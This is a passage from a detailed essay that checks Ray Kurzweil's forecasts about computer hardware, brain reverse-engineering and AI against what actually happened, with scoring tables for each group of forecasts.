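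At 32 bits, the computing power that $1,000 bought in 2025 was still about seven and a half doublings short of 10^16 cps. It will reach that level around 2038 if each doubling takes 1.7 years, or around 2044 if each takes 2.5 years. Kurzweil anticipated errors of this kind, writing that even a thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing needs would delay the singularity by only about eight years. That assumes a doubling about every 10 months. At 1.7 years per doubling, the delay would be 17 years.

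Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends on much faster growth. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by a group that studies AI forecasting, traces the date to a projection that $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s. Reaching that level from the RTX 5080's 32-bit figure would take about 41 doublings in twenty years, or one every six months.

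### Memory

Kurzweil estimated that a person's working store of knowledge takes up 10^13 bits. He reasoned that an expert masters about 100,000 chunks of knowledge in one field, and that this might be 1 percent of everything the expert knows. At a million bits per chunk, the total is 10^13 bits. He took the date of 2018 from the semiconductor industry's road map for RAM, the fast memory a computer works in.

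For $1,000 to buy 10^13 bits, or 1,250 gigabytes, RAM had to cost 80 cents per gigabyte. It cost more than ten times as much. *Stagnant PC DRAM Contract Prices in August* (Wu, 2018) put the average contract price of an 8-gigabyte module at $68, so $1,000 bought about 10^12 bits.

RAM was unusually expensive in 2018, but the forecast would have been wrong even at the lowest price in DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a running list of prices from a college for game programmers. The list has RAM at $4.00 per gigabyte in May 2016 and $12.50 in April 2018. Its lowest price, in entries that run to September 2022, is $3.15, about four times the forecast price.

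The forecast was wrong for RAM, the kind of memory Kurzweil meant, but it passes if flash storage counts. The same list puts solid-state drives at 24 cents per gigabyte in September 2018, so $1,000 bought three times the 10^13 bits he forecast. But he based the date on a chart of RAM and said the memory would be millions of times faster than the brain's, and flash takes roughly a thousand times longer than RAM to start delivering data.

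Kurzweil correctly wrote in the book that the amount of RAM a dollar buys had doubled every 1.5 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds the same average in one data set running from 1957 to 2018. But the trend slowed soon after the book came out. From 2010, the price in that data set fell only 15 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 14 years, compared with about 5 years at the average rate for the whole period.

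The price of RAM has risen since then. Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) gives a going rate of $379 for 32 gigabytes, or about $12 per gigabyte, so $1,000 bought less RAM in 2026 than in 2018. TechSpot attributes the increase to demand from AI companies and cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices had risen more than 400 percent since the start of 2024. Kurzweil wrote in the 2010 review that trends like this one continue regardless of war, peace, prosperity or recession, but the AI boom apparently reversed it.

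### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The charts that Kurzweil updated to 2008 come from chapter 2 of the book, which has more than twenty. Their record since that year is mixed.

The book's claim that the number of transistors in a processor doubles every two years held up. Intel's Pentium 4 had 125 million in early 2004, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in late 2021. That is almost exactly the predicted rate, although the Apple chip is also about four times as large. Outside computing, Kurzweil expected the cost of reading DNA to keep halving every year. It fell slightly faster, with the cost of sequencing a human genome dropping from nearly $10 million in 2007 to about $1,000 in 2019.

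Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did much worse. Kurzweil wrote that transistors had become about a thousand times faster in thirty years, or doubled in speed every three years. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor by the end of 2004. Five more doublings would have brought that to about 120 gigahertz by 2019, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 5 gigahertz. Clock speeds had already been stalled for four years by 2008, when Kurzweil's updated charts end.

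The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V^2 × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k. C and V each fall by a factor of k, and f can rise by the same factor, so each transistor uses 1/k^2 as much power. Since k^2 times more transistors fit in the same area, the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

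This stopped working around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, and k^2 times as many of them produce k^2 times as much heat. Manufacturers therefore left clock speeds roughly where they were and put several processors on each chip.

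The stall in clock speeds explains a good part of the missed forecasts. Kurzweil calculated that the price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years, and that the price of a transistor cycle, which also takes speed into account, halved every 1.1 years. The difference comes from clock speed, which doubled every three years. Adding the two growth rates gives a halving time of about 1.04 years (1/1.6 + 1/3 ≈ 1/1.04), close to his 1.1. Without faster clocks, the halving time goes back to 1.6 years, which is close to the 1.7 that Epoch AI measures for AI chips. The match may be partly luck, since Epoch AI's figure also reflects chip design and Nvidia's profit margins.

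### Were the charts any use for forecasting?

Luu thinks the end of clock-speed growth was foreseeable. According to Luu, engineers expected it so widely when Kurzweil was writing that undergraduate classes discussed it, along with the growing delay from the wires between transistors. Luu says progress briefly looked faster than exponential because companies were racing to beat an industry road map that projected Moore's law. Kurzweil then drew what looks to Luu like a cubic curve through the silicon-era points and one much older point. The old point pulls the left end of such a curve far down, which makes the right end rise steeply.

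The criticism of the curve fitting seems right, because the acceleration is the part of the forecast that failed. But Luu goes too far in writing that none of this engineering knowledge informed Kurzweil's predictions. In chapter 3 of the book, Kurzweil discusses the heat problem, notes that power rises with the square of the voltage, and says that Intel was turning to several processors per chip. His mistake was to expect parallel processors to make up for all of the lost speed.

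Other readers complain that he picked his charts selectively, and technologies that don't fit are easy to find. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a faster replacement. Kurzweil replies in the 2010 review that the law applies only to information technologies, and that asking why razors don't have eight blades yet is no objection to it. This is a fair answer about aircraft, but it doesn't explain clock speed or the price of RAM. He chose both measures himself, and they are as close to pure information technology as anything in the book.

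Kurzweil's main defense is that individual trends always run out and something new takes over. He expected Moore's law to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace it. Part of this happened. Since 2013 manufacturers have stacked flash memory cells in layers, now hundreds of them, which has helped make flash cheap. But processors are still mostly flat silicon, and nobody sells a molecular computer. Parallel graphics chips and numbers stored in fewer bits kept the price-performance of processors growing.

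Kurzweil can fairly count graphics chips as the kind of replacement he had in mind, since he named special-purpose chips in the book. But this defense gives no way to predict how soon a replacement will arrive or how fast it will improve. A few slow years are enough to make a forecast for 2020 wrong, even if growth is still roughly exponential over a century.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil's sequel, extends his chart of the price-performance of computing to 2023. The trend is still close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which supports his claim of long-run exponential growth. But the last entry, a Google chip, performs about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. By Kurzweil's own figures, price-performance still had to improve by a factor of about 75 in two years to meet his 2025 forecast.

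The table gives each hardware forecast a single mark because reading a forecast as "exists" or as "is in common use" hardly changes the result for something anyone can buy at a listed price, and the supercomputer forecast required only that the machine exist. The last three rows are trends from the charts, judged over the 2010s.

| Forecast | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10^16 cps | Early 2010s | Correct (November 2011) |
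| $1,000 buys 10^13 bits of memory | Around 2018 | Wrong for RAM, by a factor of 10; correct for flash |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 cps, with special-purpose chips and idle computers | Around 2020 | Wrong, by a factor of about 30 at 8 bits and 230 at 32 bits |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 cps | 2025 | Wrong, by a factor of about 20 at 8 bits and 180 at 32 bits |
| Transistors per processor double every two years | 2010s | Correct |
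| RAM per dollar doubles every 1.5 years | 2010s | Wrong |
| Clock speed keeps rising exponentially | 2010s | Wrong |

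## Brain reverse-engineering and artificial intelligence

Kurzweil wrote that fast hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come from brain reverse-engineering, which means working out how brain regions process information well enough to reproduce it in a computer. He expected this software about a decade after a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power, or around 2030.

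### From brain scans to software

Kurzweil expected brain scanners to improve exponentially until they could follow single connections between neurons. Researchers would use the data to model one brain region after another. Engineers would then reduce each model to its working principles, run it on hardware far faster than neurons and combine it with existing AI methods. Kurzweil wrote that researchers had already modeled a couple dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. One of his main examples is a program by the engineer Lloyd Watts that imitates part of the human hearing system and can locate and identify sounds in real time.

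Kurzweil argues that a brain region is often easier to model than the cells in it, just as it is easier to model how a pancreas regulates insulin than everything one of its cells does. He also argues that much of the brain's initial wiring must repeat, as it does in the cerebellum, because the genome is far too small to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to between 30 and 100 million.

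Most of his dates for this plan fall after the 2010s. He expects effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, microscopic robots scanning the brain from inside during the 2020s, and realistic models of every region by the late 2020s. For the 2010s he mainly offers a trend of scanning resolution doubling every year. He also writes that the tools then emerging would show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, working in real time. In chapter 1 he promises a detailed understanding of how all the brain's regions work "within two decades", or by 2025, a date that has since passed.

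### What the scanners delivered

The doubling forecast is easy to check for noninvasive scanners because Kurzweil says he measures resolution by volume. In 2005, functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, could distinguish cubes of tissue one to three millimeters wide. Fourteen doublings from the one-millimeter cube would have produced cubes about 0.04 millimeters wide by 2019. The sharpest studies of people at that time used cubes roughly half a millimeter wide, an improvement of three doublings. A scanner that researchers at Berkeley described in 2023 reached about 0.4 millimeters, or four doublings from the 2005 cube.

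Methods that require an opened skull or a transparent animal did much better. Kurzweil describes a camera whose future version would record 1,000 cells at once. In 2013 researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia recorded most of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, about once a second. By then, others were watching single synapses respond in living mice. The forecast about synapses was correct, though only for small patches of tissue. Recording with electrodes improved more slowly. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

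### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In the 2010 review, Kurzweil cited the Blue Brain Project as evidence that reverse-engineering was advancing exponentially. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started this Swiss project with IBM's support in 2005, and its team expected to simulate the entire human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer of about 16 billion neurons, by 2018. Kurzweil was more cautious and expected a full simulation of the human brain around 2029. The 2018 forecast was wrong, and although Kurzweil did not make it, it is a fair test of the progress he cited.

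Blue Brain's main result of the decade, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimeter of young rat cortex. The human neocortex has about 500,000 times as many neurons. The model included 207 types of neuron and about 37 million synapses, and it reproduced some patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. By the time the project ended in December 2024, it had built a rat model with 4.2 million neurons, still fewer than one for every 3,000 in the human neocortex.

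Markram also led the early work on the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 to simulate a human brain, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that its goals were too narrow and its management opaque. The project replaced its leadership the next year and moved toward building tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform and thousands of papers, but no working simulation of a human brain.

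Wiring maps have improved faster since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map published in April 2025 covers one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The comparable human map, published in 2024, covers about a millionth of the brain.

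The first complete map of an animal's nervous system dates from 1986 and covers the 302 neurons of a roundworm. The fly map came 38 years later, so the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. Reaching the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take another 19 doublings, or about 80 years at the historical rate and 19 years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the work has clearly sped up, but progress so far has not been close to a doubling every year.

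Simulations have grown much larger than the maps. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already run a human-scale simulation of 86 billion neurons in 2024, but its neurons are highly simplified and its connections are estimated from MRI scans. It doesn't think, though it reproduces some of the brain's overall activity and can respond to a simple visual task.

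The Fudan model shows why neuron counts are a poor measure of reverse-engineering. Anyone with enough processors can simulate 86 billion simple units, but the simulation's accuracy is limited by what researchers know about how real neurons connect and behave. In 2025, nobody understood in detail how every brain region works, so that forecast was wrong.

### The complexity brake

Critics had argued from the start that Kurzweil was measuring the wrong thing. In August 2010 he corrected the biologist PZ Myers for reporting that he expected science to understand the brain's basic principles within one decade, when he had said two. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that his complaint had never been about the timescale, and that Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond a vague appeal to exponential growth.

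Myers had a point. In the 2010 review, Kurzweil lists "the understanding of the genome and the brain" among the information technologies that his law covers. But understanding, unlike scanner resolution or database size, has no unit in which to measure a doubling, and Kurzweil never explains why it should keep pace with the data.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in October 2011 that brain reverse-engineering would fall behind Kurzweil's schedule. Their MIT Technology Review essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, starts from a point Kurzweil accepts, that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they saw of getting that software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding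 by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

Allen and Greaves called the obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces their explanation that evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. They argue that a full wiring diagram of the brain would not be enough either, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not by itself let anyone simulate flight.

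In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. His main answer was that the genome holds far too little information to specify a separate design for every circuit in the brain. He also cited IBM's Watson as evidence that software was improving. Watson had drawn much of its knowledge from ordinary documents and had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February.

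On the brain, the results since 2011 favor Allen and Greaves. The fly map has more than 8,000 cell types, and a 2023 survey of the human brain found more than 3,000. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't use it to fully predict the worm's behavior, as one would expect from the bird comparison. Kurzweil's genome argument shows that the wiring must follow rules, but a short set of rules can be very hard to work out from the brain it produces, especially after a lifetime of learning has changed the connections.

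Kurzweil's idea of reverse-engineering the brain has worked best where the wiring is most repetitive. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's motion-vision system from its wiring map. They gave all neurons of the same type the same properties and used machine learning to find values for those properties that let the network detect motion. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is close to the reverse-engineering the book describes, but it covers one part of an insect's brain and came about twenty years after the book.

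Allen and Greaves were much less accurate about AI. They thought programs built from scratch would remain narrow and brittle, and that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. A year later, a neural network whose design drew little on brain scans won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. The complexity brake they described slowed brain research, but AI researchers turned out not to need the findings.

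### Subtitles on the world

The 2010 scenario has two forecasts about AI, one about translation and one about virtual assistants. The translation forecast is odd for 2010, because Kurzweil says in chapter 5 that translation needs full human understanding to reach human quality and will be among the last tasks in which machines compete with people. The forecast therefore makes sense only if it meant fast, useful translation rather than translation as good as a person's.

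By that standard, the forecast came true in time. In the review, Kurzweil admits that no translating telephone was on sale in June 2009. Jibbigo, an iPhone application that translated speech between English and Spanish, came out that autumn. Word Lens, which he also cites, followed in December 2010. It replaced the words on a sign or menu with a translation in the phone's live camera view, which is about as close as a phone can get to "subtitles on the world". It handled only English and Spanish and translated word by word, so the results were often garbled. Earlier systems, such as the German research project Verbmobil, had translated speech by 2000, but only on narrow subjects such as arranging appointments.

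Phone translation took longer to come into common use. Google bought the maker of Word Lens in 2014 and added its camera translation to Google Translate in January 2015, along with two-way conversation. In 2016 Google switched its main languages to neural networks, which cut errors by about 60 percent on several language pairs. Camera translation covered more than 80 languages by the summer of 2019, and that December Google added a spoken interpreter to ordinary phones. Google Translate had passed 500 million users by 2016. Most of them probably used it for text, but by 2019 it was normal for travelers to point a phone at a foreign menu. The forecast therefore passes in 2010 if the technology only had to exist, and in 2019 if it had to be in common use.

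Kurzweil was wrong about the order, however. Translation was one of the first language tasks in which machines competed with people. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched professional translators on a standard set of Chinese news stories. Other researchers soon showed that judges preferred the human translations when they read whole articles, but machine translation was still much closer to human quality than the book had suggested it would be so early.

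### Assistants that don't wait to be asked

Kurzweil forecast virtual assistants that would help with searches, chores and transactions. Siri could already do this when it appeared as an iPhone application in February 2010, for example by finding a restaurant and booking a table. He also made the more ambitious forecast that assistants would step in when they noticed someone struggling. In his example, a person is trying to remember who played the queen in a film with a robot, and the assistant whispers that it was Natalie Portman in *Star Wars*.

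In 2010 Kurzweil offered Google Instant, which showed search results before the user had finished typing, as a step in this direction. It was a small step, since the user had already started to ask, and Google dropped the feature in 2017. The animated paper clip that Microsoft Office had from 1997, before the book was published, is a better example. It offered help when it guessed that a user was writing a letter. People switch off an assistant that interrupts them unless it guesses correctly most of the time, and the paper clip was so unpopular that Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001.

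Google Now, released for Android phones in 2012, made safer guesses, using the owner's calendar, email and location to show when to leave for an appointment or whether a flight was late. It could not detect that its owner was trying to remember an actress's name, but it satisfies the existence reading by the end of 2013 if showing information unasked counts as stepping forward.

The most widely used assistants waited for a user's request. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon began selling the Echo speaker, with its assistant Alexa, in 2014. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 46 percent of American adults used voice assistants, which mostly answered questions and carried out simple commands. Assistants of the kind Kurzweil described did not come into common use in the 2010s.

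Products much closer to the forecast arrived in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could carry out chores on websites, but it acted on request and asked for confirmation before buying anything. Pulse, which OpenAI added that September, prepared daily updates without being asked. OpenAI combined the two in personal agents called Dots, which it launched in September 2026 and opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases proactively, through whatever accounts the user connects, so they cover the chores and transactions in the forecast, sixteen years after its date.

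Physical chores are further behind. Kurzweil wrote in chapter 5 that in ten years people would probably think machines could clean a house. In 2015, and still in 2019, robots could do little housework beyond vacuuming floors. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't been trained in, but it was slow and made mistakes.

### Did AI come from the brain?

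Modern AI uses neural networks, whose basic idea comes from the brain, and Kurzweil deserves credit for taking them seriously when many researchers preferred other methods. He explains that such a network starts with random connection strengths and adjusts them according to whether its answers are right. He says that the hardest part of the engineering is providing the lessons, and that future AI could educate itself from the knowledge available online. He also points out that only one machine has to learn a skill, because the others can copy the result. Developers of language models work in much this way, training a network on a large part of the internet and then running many copies of it.

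Kurzweil expected neural networks to improve by becoming more like the brain. He writes that the trend was toward "more realistic and more complex models" of biological networks, drawing on reverse-engineering. The field instead moved away from biological realism. AlexNet, which won the image-recognition contest in 2012, used very simple artificial neurons. One part of its design, in which the same small detector scans the whole image, goes back to studies of the cat's visual system around 1960. It was trained by backpropagation, which works backward from each error to adjust the connections. Kurzweil says in the book that real brains probably can't learn this way.

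The main changes since the 1980s were more data and more computing power. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs using two gaming graphics cards. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they chose it largely because it ran well on parallel chips. Kurzweil's hardware theory therefore explains the rise of AI better than his brain theory does, even though computing power did not become as cheap as he forecast.

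AI has so far contributed more to reverse-engineering the brain than it has gained from it. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that neural networks trained only to recognize objects could predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to pictures, and that networks better at recognizing objects made better predictions. Connectome researchers also rely on neural networks to trace neurons through millions of microscope images.

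Kurzweil could defend his forecast by pointing to chapter 5, where he describes a toolkit with some methods taken directly from the brain, some only inspired by it and some unrelated to it. Almost any successful AI would fit that description. In the same chapter he makes a more definite claim that turned out to be wrong. He writes that no simple tricks "short of fully mastering the principles of human intelligence" will let a computer convincingly imitate human conversation, even in text. Language models do this, although nobody has mastered those principles.

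His forecast of effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s has a mixed result for the same reason. It was roughly right if he meant software that can do a wide range of intellectual work, and very few people in 2005 would have given such an early date. It was wrong about models of how human intelligence works, which are the subject of chapter 4.

The forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is not yet due. In 2008 the best program in an annual contest, Elbot, convinced 3 of 12 judges that it was human, a result Kurzweil cites in the review. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. This result doesn't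 settle Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which has much stricter rules and runs until the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must fool at least two judges and rank as more human than some of the people. Kurzweil wrote in the book that people would announce a pass too early and that he would probably be among those who disputed it.

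| Forecast | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of noninvasive brain scans doubles every year | 2010s | Wrong |
| New tools show single synapses at work | No exact date | Correct, in small patches of tissue |
| Machines can clean a house | About 2015 | Not in the decade |
| Simulation of the whole human neocortex (Blue Brain's forecast) | 2018 | Wrong |
| Detailed understanding of every brain region | 2025 | Wrong |
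| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Roughly correct for what software can do; wrong for models of the brain |
| Real-time translation (No. 8) | 2010 | Existence: 2010; common use: 2019 |
| Virtual assistants that step in unasked (No. 10) | 2010 | Existence: 2013; common use: not in the decade |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
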